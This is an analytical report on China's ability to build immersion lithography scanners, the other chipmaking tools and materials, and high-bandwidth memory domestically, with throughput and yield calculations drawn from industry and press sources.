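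The light also has to be almost a single colour, because glass bends each wavelength slightly differently and a spread of wavelengths blurs the focus. The laser's gas naturally emits light across several hundred picometres (trillionths of a metre), but nearly all the laser's energy must fall within about 0.3 picometres. The width of that range also has to stay steady from pulse to pulse, because small variations change the width of the printed lines. Kim reports in *Cymer qualifies new argon fluoride (ArF) light source* that Cymer introduced a new immersion laser in 2020 to reduce errors in where the edges of a pattern fall.

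China's main contender is Beijing RSLaser Opto-Electronics, another Habo investment. TrendForce reports that it has supplied light sources for SMEE's older DUV machines. A post on the Chinese financial site East Money, cited by TrendForce, says SMEE's 28 nm immersion scanner also uses an RSLaser source and is in the final stage of customer validation. A May 2026 industry report by LeadLeo (2026), a Chinese consultancy, also says SMEE's machine is in validation. Neither account gives the laser's power or lifetime.

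Reliability may be harder to achieve than power. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy, but "having one that works very stably at such high power is difficult". Fluorine corrodes the electrodes, and in a mature laser the chamber that holds the gas wears out after tens of billions of pulses.

Some Chinese researchers hope to replace gas lasers with solid-state ones. 陳, writing for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, describes a solid-state laser from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that produces 193 nm light with a spectral width of less than 0.11 picometres. That is narrow enough for lithography, but the laser's average power is 70 milliwatts, less than 1/800 of the 60 watts produced by the excimer laser it would have to replace. The article's suggestion that it could support 3 nm chips is therefore very premature.

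### Stages and water

The wafer stage moves the wafer under the lens while another stage moves the mask in the opposite direction, four times as fast. Their movements have to stay synchronised to within a few nanometres, or the pattern blurs. ASML's scanners have two wafer stages, so the machine can measure the next wafer while it exposes the current one. A scanner with a single wafer stage would have to stop exposing during those measurements.

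Older scanners track the stage with interferometers, which bounce laser beams off mirrors on the sides of the stage. The beams cross tens of centimetres of air, and small changes in its temperature can shift the reading by nanometres. ASML's NXT machines instead use encoders, which read a fine grating from about a centimetre away, so much less air can disturb the measurement. But the gratings have to be extremely regular and cover an area larger than the wafer.

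Nikkei Asia reports that the stage that the Dutch supplier VDL makes for ASML's newest EUV machine is accurate to less than a nanometre and corrects its position 20,000 times a second. The leading Chinese maker of twin stages is U-Precision, a spin-off from Tsinghua University that has worked with SMEE. There is very little public evidence about how well its stages would work in an immersion scanner. *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a defence forum discussion, mentions a Guangdong research grant that ran from 2021 to 2024 for grating measurement in 14 nm scanners. The grant shows that Chinese researchers were working on the right problem, but not that they solved it.

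The immersion hood surrounds the bottom of the lens and keeps a film of very pure water between the lens and the moving wafer. If the wafer moves too fast, the edge of the film breaks up and leaves droplets, which can ruin dies. Bubbles do similar damage. Droplets also cool the wafer as they evaporate, and silicon shrinks as it cools. A temperature change of 0.01°C alters the radius of a 300 mm wafer by about 4 nm. The scanner can correct uniform shrinkage, but shrinkage from uneven cooling is much harder to correct. ASML designs its own hoods. In China, a Zhejiang University spin-off called Qier has worked on them.

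### How the parts limit speed

The laser and the wafer stage together limit how many exposures a scanner can make per hour. During each exposure, the wafer moves past a narrow strip of light. The fastest speed at which the photoresist still gets enough light is

v = P / (D × w)

where P is the power that reaches the wafer, D the dose and w the width of the strip, 26 mm. If a tenth of a 60-watt laser's light gets through and the dose is 30 mJ/cm², the wafer can move at 0.77 metres per second.

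The stage has to reach that speed before each field, the rectangle that the scanner prints in one pass, and slow down afterwards. The time per wafer is therefore roughly

T = N × (s/v + 2v/a) + t

where N is the number of fields, s the distance the stage travels during each exposure, a its acceleration, and t the time for swapping wafers and other tasks. Reasonable values are 96 fields, 40 mm, 30 m/s² and 3 seconds. These give about 13 seconds per wafer, or 280 wafers an hour, close to the 275 that ASML specifies for the NXT:1980Di.

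The same formula shows how weaker parts would slow the scanner:

| Laser power | Stage acceleration | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | Wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 W | 30 m/s² | 280 | 230 |
| 40 W | 30 m/s² | 260 | 180 |
| 60 W | 10 m/s² | 180 | 180 |
| 40 W | 10 m/s² | 180 | 160 |
| 20 W | 10 m/s² | 160 | 100 |

With a fast stage and a low dose, a 40-watt laser would make the scanner only 7% slower than a 60-watt one, because a slower sweep also needs less time for acceleration and braking. A slow stage slows the scanner much more, and a stronger laser barely offsets this. A poor immersion hood has a similar effect. If the water film broke up above 0.25 metres per second, even the best combination in the table would drop to 180 wafers an hour.

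The earlier assumption of 100 exposures an hour for a Chinese scanner matches the worst combination in the table, with a 20-watt laser, a slow stage and a high dose. A Chinese scanner could plausibly be faster. But the formula ignores the time a stage needs to stop vibrating, and at the higher dose it gives ASML's machines a higher throughput than SemiAnalysis did when it estimated 165 exposures an hour for SMIC's older models.

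The laser's lifetime affects how much of the month the scanner can work. At the higher dose, each wafer exposure takes about 60,000 pulses of 10 mJ. The slower Chinese scanner assumed earlier makes 44,000 exposures a month, so its laser would fire 2.6 billion pulses a month. The laser's chamber would need replacing every 15 months if it lasted 40 billion pulses, or every two months if it lasted only 5 billion.

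### How the parts limit overlay

Errors from the lens, the stages, the alignment sensors and the wafer's temperature all add to overlay, again as squares if they are independent. Suppose the lens contributes 1.5 nm and the other three 1 nm each. The total is

√(1.5² + 1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.3 nm

That leaves about 4.4 nm of the 5 nm margin on N+3's lowest wires to cover errors in the width of the wires and cuts. Doubling the lens error alone leaves 3.6 nm. Doubling all four errors leaves only 2 nm, which is probably too little.

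Judging by these hypothetical numbers, a Chinese scanner could work with one mediocre subsystem if the rest were close to ASML's standard. A scanner with a Zeiss lens and a Chinese stage might therefore work quite well, but replacing the lens with a Chinese one could make the scanner unfit for the finest layers, even if the new lens was good enough for 28 nm chips.

Some lens errors cancel out when the same scanner prints both layers, which is one reason for a fab to send each wafer back to the same machine.

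### Parts from Japan and from old ASML machines

Nobody has publicly identified the Japanese parts in Aishengna's scanner. Gigaphoton's laser is an obvious candidate, because the only other established supplier belongs to ASML. Other candidates are calcium fluoride, precision ceramics and encoders, which Japanese companies also make. These are guesses, and Aishengna's machine may not have the same parts as the Yuliangsheng prototypes that the Financial Times described.

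One Tom's Hardware article seems to attribute the 2026 production delays to the suppliers of these Japanese parts. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) attributes them to local suppliers. TrendForce's account is more likely because it follows The Information's reporting more closely. If it is right, some Chinese suppliers struggled to deliver parts for even about five machines.

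China could stockpile lasers fairly easily. A laser is a separate unit connected to the scanner by an enclosed beam path, so engineers can also take one from an old ASML machine without dismantling the optics. But the lasers would need a continuing supply of replacement chambers. Most immersion lasers have two chambers, so replacing each one every 15 months takes 1.6 a year per scanner. The 36 scanners that SMIC might have by the end of 2030 in the middle case would use about 58 chambers a year, or nearly 300 over five years. China could manage to stockpile that many if the sellers didn't notice, and RSLaser might learn to refurbish used chambers.

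Stockpiling lenses is much harder. Since Zeiss sells only to ASML, most second-hand lenses presumably come from ASML scanners. Moving a lens from a working NXT:1980i into a Chinese scanner would replace a good machine with a worse one. This would make sense only if the ASML scanner were beyond repair, or if the purpose were to learn how to build the rest of the machine.

Chinese fabs already compete for these parts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* lists wafer stages, optical elements and sensors among the components they reportedly get through secondary channels. Buyers for China's EUV prototype have also used networks of intermediary companies to hide who wanted the parts, according to the AI Futures Project. Old lenses could probably equip prototypes and perhaps the first dozen or two production scanners, but not 20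 new machines every year.

### Which part is slowest to multiply?

The table below shows roughly what different production rates would require. It assumes that a lens takes a year to make, which may be an overestimate for DUV, and leaves out rejected parts.

| Scanners built per year | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lens elements | 75–100 | 300–400 | 1,500–2,000 |
| Complete lenses in progress at any time | 5 | 20 | 100 |
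| Wafer stages | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| Lasers | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Replacement laser chambers per year for those scanners | 8 | 32 | 160 |

Projection lenses are probably the slowest part to scale up. Once a company has a reliable laser or stage, it can build more by buying more components and training more assembly workers. Making more lenses requires more polishing machines, but the final corrections depend on people who have already corrected many lenses. Staff at a manufacturer that makes five lenses a year get little practice, and they may not discover a mistake until the lens is almost finished.

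Manufacturers also have to commit to lenses well before anyone orders the scanners, because the lenses take so long to make. In the fast case in the previous section, China builds 80 scanners in 2030. If each lens takes a year, Chinese companies would have to start 1,200 to 1,600 large elements in 2029, before anyone had shown that a Chinese lens could print 7 nm-class chips in volume. The middle case of 40 scanners in 2030 is more believable, but it still requires a big expansion in optics by 2029. China seems unlikely to reach 100 scanners a year before the early 2030s.

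China may have a usable lens that the Financial Times' sources didn't know about. SMEE claims that Chinese suppliers provide over 90% of key components, which could include a Chinese lens for its immersion scanner, and Aishengna has taken in some of SMEE's staff. But SMEE helps Yuliangsheng develop its scanners, so if SMEE had a lens ready for production, Yuliangsheng would have little reason to look for second-hand Zeiss lenses.

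### What could speed it up

Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. *光刻为半导体设备之巅，冰山峰顶待国产曙光* (张, 2023), a Chinese broker's report, estimates the world market for lithography parts at $7 billion a year or more. China's national chip fund raised about $48 billion for its third phase in 2024, and lithography is one of its priorities. The government can therefore pay for duplicate factories and rejected lenses that a commercial supplier could not afford.

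Foreign expertise may help more than money. In a 2021 CSET survey cited by the AI Futures Project, seven industry experts rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. Sources in China's EUV project said the project's prototype would have been almost impossible without former ASML employees. CSIS describes SiCarrier as hiring aggressively from foreign competitors, and a source told Nikkei Asia that Huawei had recruited optics and simulation experts for its research institutes in Germany.

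About 100 recent graduates on the EUV project reverse-engineer components by taking them apart and putting them back together, and they earn bonuses for success. This should help with stages, hoods and laser chambers, where a close copy may work as well as the original. It will help less with lenses, for the reasons above, or with the software that corrects errors across the whole machine.

Even hired experts know only part of the scanner. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who work on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. The parts must also work together in a fab. An executive at a Chinese equipment maker recalled a customer saying that its SMEE scanner, a much simpler machine than Aishengna's, still didn't work properly after a year on site.

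## Which other tools and materials would an all-domestic fab lack?

A scanner exposes each wafer a few dozen times, but making a chip takes 400 to 600 steps, according to *Global Semiconductor Process Control Equipment Market Growth*, a market-research report. Other machines perform most of those steps, and China builds good versions of many of them. But each wafer has to pass through nearly every type of machine. An all-domestic fab with excellent etching machines but poor inspection tools can still make chips, but it will have to discard many of them.

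### How much of each tool is Chinese

Reports put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2025 at either 23% or 35%, depending on the measure. Chinese tools accounted for 23% of fabs' spending on new equipment and 35% of the machines installed, according to data from the Chinese research firm JW Insights cited by 이 (2026) in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) also puts the share close to 23%, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% by 2030.

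The 35% Chinese share probably covers only the machines added in 2025, though it is supposed to cover every machine already in the fabs. The share was 25% a year earlier. If the total number of machines grew by a quarter in 2025, three-quarters of the new ones would have to be Chinese to raise the overall share from 25% to 35%.

Counting machines can also make China's lithography industry look stronger than it is. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports a Chinese share of 18% in lithography and says state-backed buyers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and components in 2025, worth 850 million yuan in all. Those orders averaged less than $300,000 each, while an immersion scanner costs tens of millions of dollars. Dohmen and Feldgoise's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) puts China's share of world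 lithography sales at 0.2%.

In the table below, the spending shares come from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) and the world shares come from Dohmen and Feldgoise.

| Tool | Chinese share of spending in China, 2025 | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Evidence of advanced use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 30% | 10.2%, including cleaning | Reported at SMIC's advanced fabs |
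| Deposition | Over 30% | 9.8% | Reported at SMIC's advanced fabs |
| Cleaning | Over 30%, grouped with etching | Included in etching | Firm orders at 28 nm; reported beyond |
| Polishing | Over 30% | 12.6% | SMIC uses them; process not stated |
| Furnaces | No separate figure | No separate figure | Most of the furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines |
| Coater-developers | About 12% | No separate figure | 28 nm |
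| Ion implanters | About 12% | Up 2.8 points in a year | Unclear |
| Metrology | About 12%, including inspection | No separate figure | Reported for multipatterning, without details |
| Defect inspection | Included in metrology | No separate figure | None clear at 7 nm |
| Lithography | Under 5% | 0.2% | Immersion scanners in testing |

These market shares don't measure what the tools can do. CSET warns against using market share to judge a company's specific capabilities, and Yole finds that Chinese toolmakers have gained most in older and specialised processes. A 30% share of etching could consist almost entirely of machines for making chips at 28 nm and older nodes.

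### The stronger tools at 7 nm

At 7 nm, Chinese tools are strongest in etching. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an analysis of China's chip industry, describes machines from Naura, China's largest toolmaker, as a cornerstone of multipatterning at the country's advanced fabs. Naura's rival AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). TrendForce reports that an AMEC machine for 5 nm has entered validation at TSMC. Validation comes before production, but machines that reach it can usually do the job.

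American export controls helped these companies by removing their competition. The memory maker YMTC had no access to American tools after 2022, so it worked with AMEC and Naura, which learned from production wafers they would otherwise never have seen. *Innovation under Pressure* predicts that this experience will carry over to logic chips, though it says memory is somewhat easier to make.

China is weaker in atomic layer deposition than its overall share of deposition tools suggests. This technique builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and fabs commonly use it for the thin films that set the line spacing in self-aligned patterning. CSET put China's share of world sales of these machines at under 1% in 2024. According to Bernstein, AMEC and Piotech, another Chinese toolmaker, both sell them, so the share has probably grown. But SMIC's N+3 process depends on these machines, and good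 Chinese tools for thicker films can't replace them.

### Metrology and inspection

Metrology tools measure what the fab meant to make, and inspection tools look for what it didn't.

To measure overlay, the fab prints small targets in two successive layers, and an optical tool measures how far apart their centres are. To measure critical dimensions, the widths of the finest lines and gaps, the fab images the lines with a scanning electron microscope. A faster method is to shine light on a grating and calculate the shape of its lines from the reflection, but this gives an average over many lines and can miss one bad one. Inspection tools compare each die with its neighbours and flag any differences, which are then examined more closely with an electron microscope.

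Inspection is difficult mainly because a wafer is enormous compared with a defect. At a pixel size of 50 nm, a 300 mm wafer has about 28 trillion pixels, so scanning it in an hour means processing 8 billion pixels a second. The tool must also distinguish real defects from harmless variation in colour or thickness. Fabs therefore inspect only some wafers, after only some steps.

Multipatterning needs much more measurement because each line depends on several earlier steps. On N+3's second layer of wires, for instance, the scanner prints ridges 76 nm apart, and the final pitch is 38 nm. If the ridges and the films on their sides are both 19 nm wide, all the gaps between the films are also 19 nm:

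gap where a ridge stood = r

gap between neighbouring ridges = 76 − r − 2f

Here r is the width of the ridge and f is the thickness of the film. If both are 1 nm too large, the gaps alternate between 20 and 16 nm. An overlay measurement won't reveal this problem, because the scanner may have aligned everything perfectly. The fab has to measure the ridge, the film and the finished lines separately. Quadruple patterning adds another film and more measurements. These measurements are in addition to the 59 to 65 overlay measurements that van den Brink expected for 7 nm without EUV.

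Foreign companies dominate every part of the market for process control tools. LP Information's *Semiconductor Process Control Systems Industry Forecast* lists ASML and the American company KLA as the leaders in measuring overlay, KLA and Applied Materials in inspecting patterned wafers, and Hitachi and Applied Materials in electron microscopes that measure line widths. Eight companies have nearly 90% of world sales.

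China's main challengers to KLA are Skyverse, which makes optical inspection and overlay tools, Jingce, whose tools measure films and line widths, and RSIC, which started with film-thickness tools. None comes close to KLA's range of tools or its decades of images of real defects. Yole Group says China's effort is concentrated on optical tools, so the gap may be wider in electron-beam tools. *Innovation under Pressure* says that Chinese metrology tools work well with multipatterning, but it doesn't name a tool or a layer. This is weak evidence that they can make the measurements N+3 needs, where an error of 1 nm matters.

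TrendForce reports that the industry association puts Chinese companies' share of metrology at 25%, twice Yole's figure. The association probably counts machines while Yole counts revenue, and Chinese companies sell the cheaper machines.

SMIC can use its foreign machines to help improve Chinese ones. A Naura engineer told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the data and settings from their foreign machines with local toolmakers. For example, a fab can measure the same wafer on a KLA machine and a Skyverse machine, and Skyverse can adjust its own until the measurements match. This requires a working KLA machine, so China has good reason to calibrate its own tools before it loses foreign support.

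### How a missing inspection tool lowers output

Suppose an all-domestic fab starts 1,000 N+3 wafers a month for the Ascend 950. About 200 of them go through one of the five machines that etch a particular layer. That machine begins to shed particles, which halves the number of working dies on each wafer it handles.

With a good inspection tool, engineers might find the fault in two days, after it has affected 13 wafers. Without one, they may not notice until the finished dies fail their electrical tests. If the layer comes halfway through SMIC's six-month process, those tests come three months later, after the fault has affected 600 wafers. The fab loses half the working dies on those wafers, the equivalent of 300 wafers or 2.5% of the year's production. With four such faults in a year, it would lose 10%. The fab would still start the same number of wafers.

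The fab also wastes scanner time, because a ruined wafer that nobody catches continues through dozens more exposures.

Slower learning costs even more. A new fab full of new machines might begin with 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre, compared with the 0.33 assumed earlier for SMIC's N+3. By the earlier yield formula, only 14% of 400 mm² dies would work. Suppose good inspection allows engineers to halve the defect density every two years, and poor inspection stretches that to four. Before packaging losses, the fab's yearly output would be:

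| Time since opening | Defects per cm², good inspection | H100e a year | Defects per cm², poor inspection | H100e a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.50 | 59,000 | 0.50 | 59,000 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 161,000 | 0.35 | 106,000 |
| 4 years | 0.125 | 266,000 | 0.25 | 161,000 |

After four years, poor inspection reduces this fab's output by about 40%. That estimate relies on guessed learning rates, but poor inspection does delay engineers, because they must either cut a wafer open and examine it under a microscope, which takes hours and destroys the sample, or wait months for the electrical tests.

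Using many new machines at once makes faults harder to trace. The AI Futures Project points out that inexperienced engineers may not be able to tell whether a fault comes from the scanner or another step. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT had already lost significant yield by using Chinese equipment, and both still had foreign machines for comparison, which an all-domestic fab would lack.

### Coater-developers

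The coater-developer, often called a track, coats each wafer with photoresist, bakes it and passes it directly to the scanner. When the wafer comes back, the track bakes it again and develops the pattern.

Fabs connect the two machines so that each wafer is baked soon after exposure, with the same delay every time. Light releases acid in the resist, and the second bake lets that acid change the surrounding polymer so that it dissolves, or stops dissolving, in the developer. Traces of ammonia in the air can neutralise the acid before the bake, so if some wafers wait two minutes and others twenty, their lines will have different widths. The bake temperature also has to be even across the wafer, since a one-degree difference can change a line's width by a nanometre or more.

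The pair therefore runs only as fast as the slower machine, and a breakdown in either stops both. The slower Chinese scanner assumed earlier makes 100 exposures an hour and works 60% of the time. If its track works 90% of the time and the two break down independently, the pair works 54% of the time. That reduces the scanner's output on N+3 from about 880 wafers a month to 790. If the track can also handle only 80 wafers an hour, output drops to about 630.

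Japan's Tokyo Electron has a near-monopoly on the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. *芯源微(688037.SH)*, a Chinese broker's report (Ge 2025), describes Kingsemi as the only Chinese company that makes them in volume for chip fabrication. Kingsemi sells a model for immersion lithography, and by 2024 its machines covered processes at 28 nm and above. It was also testing a faster design with customers, to keep up with faster scanners. Ge recommends buying Kingsemi's shares, and so has no reason to understate the company's progress, but doesn't claim that the machines are ready for 7 nm.

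Speed may matter less than that suggests, because China's first scanners will probably be slow too. A track that is too slow for an ASML scanner running at 275 wafers an hour could easily keep up with a Chinese one running at 100. Baking wafers evenly and coating them cleanly are harder requirements, because the track could leave a particle on the wafer at each of 50 exposures. Kingsemi now has more resources to work on both because Naura took control of the company in 2025.

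### Ion implanters

An ion implanter fires charged atoms, such as boron or arsenic, into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. High-current implanters put large numbers of atoms near the surface, while high-energy ones put smaller numbers much deeper. Two American companies dominate the market, with Applied Materials strongest in high-current machines and Axcelis in high-energy ones.

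A weak high-current machine is mostly just slow. The time it needs for one wafer is

t = q × φ × A / I

where q is the charge of one ion, φ the number of ions needed per unit of area, A the area of the wafer and I the beam current. A dose of 10¹⁵ ions per square centimetre takes 11 seconds with a beam of 10 milliamps and almost two minutes with 1 milliamp. A fab can make up for this by buying more machines.

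Too little energy is harder to work around, because ions that are too slow stop too near the surface. Engineers can remove two electrons from each atom instead of one, which doubles the energy it gains from the same voltage but makes the beam much weaker.

Until recently, only two Chinese companies sold implanters in volume: Kingstone, which belongs to the Shanghai company Wanye Enterprises, and a subsidiary of the state-owned electronics group CETC. In 2021, Yang and Tao of the broker BOC International found in *12英寸工艺设备国产化* that Chinese companies had won fewer than 5% of implanter orders on four major production lines. Yole's estimate of 12% of spending in 2025 suggests progress, and China gained more world market share in implanters that year than in any other type of tool. But neither percentage separates high-energy machines from the rest.

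Implanters are probably a smaller problem than metrology for 7 nm logic. They don't have to draw the finest lines, and a fab can do most implantation with machines that are many years old.

### SiCarrier

SiCarrier, the toolmaker that owns half of Yuliangsheng, is trying to supply almost every type of chipmaking tool. It showed about 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, covering etching, deposition, metrology and testing. Tom's Hardware reports that by September investors valued it at 65 billion yuan ($9.6 billion) and that it had more than 10 billion yuan in orders.

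A tool shown at a trade fair may be years from production. SiCarrier claims that most of China's advanced fabs are using or testing its machines, and *Innovation under Pressure* says this is probably true of SMIC, YMTC, Hua Hong and Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen fab in Huawei's network. But the paper describes SiCarrier's scale, revenue and customer base as unverified, and judges that SiCarrier still trails AMEC in advanced etching and Naura in deposition and furnaces. In October 2025, media reports presented SiCarrier's new design software as a breakthrough for chips, but it was for laying out circuit boards.

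SiCarrier could still matter a great deal for inspection, where the other Chinese companies are small. It works closely with Huawei's fabs, which gives it production data that toolmakers normally struggle to get. No yield or speed figures from those fabs are public.

### Photoresist, masks and software

Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography, according to Tom's Hardware. Japanese companies make most of the rest. Photoresist is hard to stockpile because it usually degrades within about a year.

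The problem with Chinese photoresist is quality rather than quantity. If each coating takes 2 millilitres, an N+3 wafer with 50 immersion exposures uses a tenth of a litre, and a fab starting 1,000 wafers a month needs 1,200 litres a year. A filing by the Chinese materials company Dinglong, reposted on *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, describes new orders from two leading chipmakers for almost 1,000 gallons (about 3,800 litres). Dinglong's plant, which opened in March 2026, can make 300 tonnes a year, nearly 80 times the amount ordered. But both figures combine resists for 193 nm and 248 nm light, and the filing doesn't specify which chips the customers make with them. A resist that works at 28 nm may leave lines too rough for N+3, and a fab has to run test wafers for months to find out.

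Chen (2026) reports in *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* that Chinese suppliers are also moving into other advanced materials. If Japan stopped its exports, a fab could probably switch to Chinese resist, but with lower yields at first.

Masks are less urgent because a fab can use the same set for thousands of wafers. Qingyi, one of China's larger independent mask makers, was still developing masks for 28 nm chips, according to *Innovation under Pressure*. The electron-beam machines that write the most advanced masks come mainly from Japan's NuFlare and Austria's IMS. But if a chip needs 80 masks and each takes ten hours to write, one machine can produce the set in about five weeks. The mask writers already in China could therefore supply several AI chip designs for years, though the masks would not be all-domestic down to the components.

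Design software hardly limits production, because a fab doesn't need new software to keep making a finished design. Losing updates from the American companies that lead in this software would slow the design of new chips, but Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, already writes some of its own design software. *Innovation under Pressure* says HiSilicon probably also has the source code of one of the major foreign programs.

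### The 50% rule and other targets

The Chinese government reportedly has a rule on buying Chinese equipment for new fabs, but it has never published the rule, and *Innovation under Pressure* suggests that it isn't written down. Officials usually reject proposals with less than 50% Chinese equipment, according to industry sources, but they aim the rule mainly at older chips and give advanced fabs considerable leeway. The rule therefore increases Chinese toolmakers' income and experience without forcing SMIC to use their tools on the hardest steps of a 7 nm process.

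Other targets go further. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants about 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Nikkei Asia reports that the city of Beijing's last five-year plan called for a fully domestic supply chain for chip equipment, and that chipmakers were accepting lower quality and efficiency in the short term to get there.

*China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that toolmakers have orders into 2027, but that component shortages could delay deliveries. The industry also duplicates much of its effort. A trade association official said in *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (Yicai, 2026) that dozens of companies make key tools for every process, with no major differences between their products. Mergers would help most in inspection, where a company needs a large budget and a wide variety of wafers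 to learn from.

### Does an all-domestic line exist?

*Innovation under Pressure* claims that YMTC already has a fully domestic line for advanced NAND, the flash memory used for storage, and that its third fab will reportedly be entirely domestic. This is very hard to believe if "domestic" includes lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* says only that the third fab has passed the 50% threshold for domestic tools. YMTC plans to buy up to 70% of the tools for its fourth fab from Chinese companies, which Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*, calls a substantial increase over its existing operations. Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, adds that advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment. The claim may refer to a line without American tools, or to one where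 everything except the lithography scanners is Chinese.

There is no good evidence that any logic production line at 28 nm or below uses only Chinese tools. SMIC's 28 nm lines may be the closest. Naura supplies more than 60% of their furnaces, according to TrendForce, but Chinese immersion scanners are still in testing. Pengxinwei is the most likely to attempt a more advanced all-Chinese line. *Innovation under Pressure* predicts that it will become a testbed for an all-Chinese set of tools, starting at 14 nm and then moving to 7 nm. For now, Huawei's fabs also use some ASML scanners.

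The Chinese academics and executives who proposed a trial all-Chinese 7 nm line by 2030 evidently didn't think the country had one yet. If the line opened that year with the defect density in the example above, each wafer would supply about 5 H100e at first. The line would take until 2032 with good inspection tools, or 2034 with poor ones, to reach the 13 H100e per wafer used in earlier estimates.

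## How much high-bandwidth memory could China make by itself?

An Ascend 950DT needs four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so making one with only Chinese-built tools requires a memory line as well as a logic line. HBM consists of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, in a package that is unusually difficult to make. Chinese companies make plenty of ordinary DRAM, but they still struggle to turn it into HBM.

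### From DRAM wafer to stack

A DRAM die has billions of cells, each of which stores one bit as charge in a capacitor. For HBM, the manufacturer also etches thousands of holes into each die and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias are a few micrometres wide and about 50 micrometres deep, and they carry signals and power between the dies in a stack.

The manufacturer then tests the dies, glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds the back of the wafer until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick. After adding solder bumps, it cuts the wafer and stacks the good dies, usually eight or 12, on a base die that handles communication with the accelerator. SK Hynix melts all the solder in a stack at once, then fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, planned to use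 the same method. The main alternative is to bond the dies with heat and pressure through a thin film.

One bad die or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n dies works with probability

Y = pⁿ

| Success rate per layer | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Manufacturers must test the dies before stacking them. If only 35% of the dies worked and the manufacturer stacked them in eights without testing them, only about one stack in 4,400 would work. But testing beforehand can't prevent damage during stacking, and a single cracked die wastes the working dies in the same stack.

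Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of the dies CXMT makes for eight-high HBM3 are good and that 70% of its stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. A 70% survival rate over eight layers implies a success rate of 95.6% per layer. At that rate only 59% of 12-high stacks would survive, and each working stack would use up 59 dies instead of 33, which is almost 80% more dies for 50% more memory.

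### CXMT and XMC in late 2026

CXMT seems to be skipping a generation of high-bandwidth memory. In February it was still making HBM2, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). By June it was struggling to make HBM3 reliably, and Wang and colleagues thought it might go straight to HBM3E, the next version. Tom's Hardware reported in September (*CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*) that CXMT had started making HBM3E before the memory had fully passed its tests. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, were trying it with their processors.

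Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published in late October, cited two people who put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. The yield fits Wang and colleagues' estimate for HBM3, but Reuters doesn't specify whether it applies to dies or finished stacks. If it applies to dies, and 70% of stacks survive assembly, 14% to 21% of the memory would be usable.

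Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. But Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name, without revealing who made it. Huawei's 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second from four stacks, so each stack must deliver about 1 terabyte per second. A standard HBM3 stack reaches about 0.8, and an HBM3E stack about 1.2. One of Reuters' sources described the performance of CXMT's HBM3E as closer to that of SK Hynix's HBM3, so standard CXMT stacks would probably be too slow. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design that avoids the limits of the industry standard. If they don't, some of Huawei's own-brand memory may be foreign. A teardown of a 950DT could show who made its memory.

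Much less is known about XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan. In 2024 TrendForce reported that XMC was building a plant to process 3,000 HBM wafers a month. XMC and Huawei denied that they were developing HBM together, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high-bandwidth memory chips amid US restrictions*. DIGITIMES's *YMTC Holdings exits XMC as state-backed Optics Valley investor takes control* (2026) reports that YMTC's parent company has since agreed to sell its 39% stake in XMC to a state-backed Wuhan investor. A third company, JHICC, makes HBM2E, but mainly for testing and niche uses, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

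CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, at a higher profit margin. Its stock-market prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Chinese chip designers prefer foreign HBM when they can get it, though Reuters' sources said it can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Rapid expansion of Chinese HBM will therefore probably depend on government pressure, which Wang and colleagues include in their forecast.

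### From wafers to accelerators

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was starting about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, of which 5,000 were for HBM. They expect it to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

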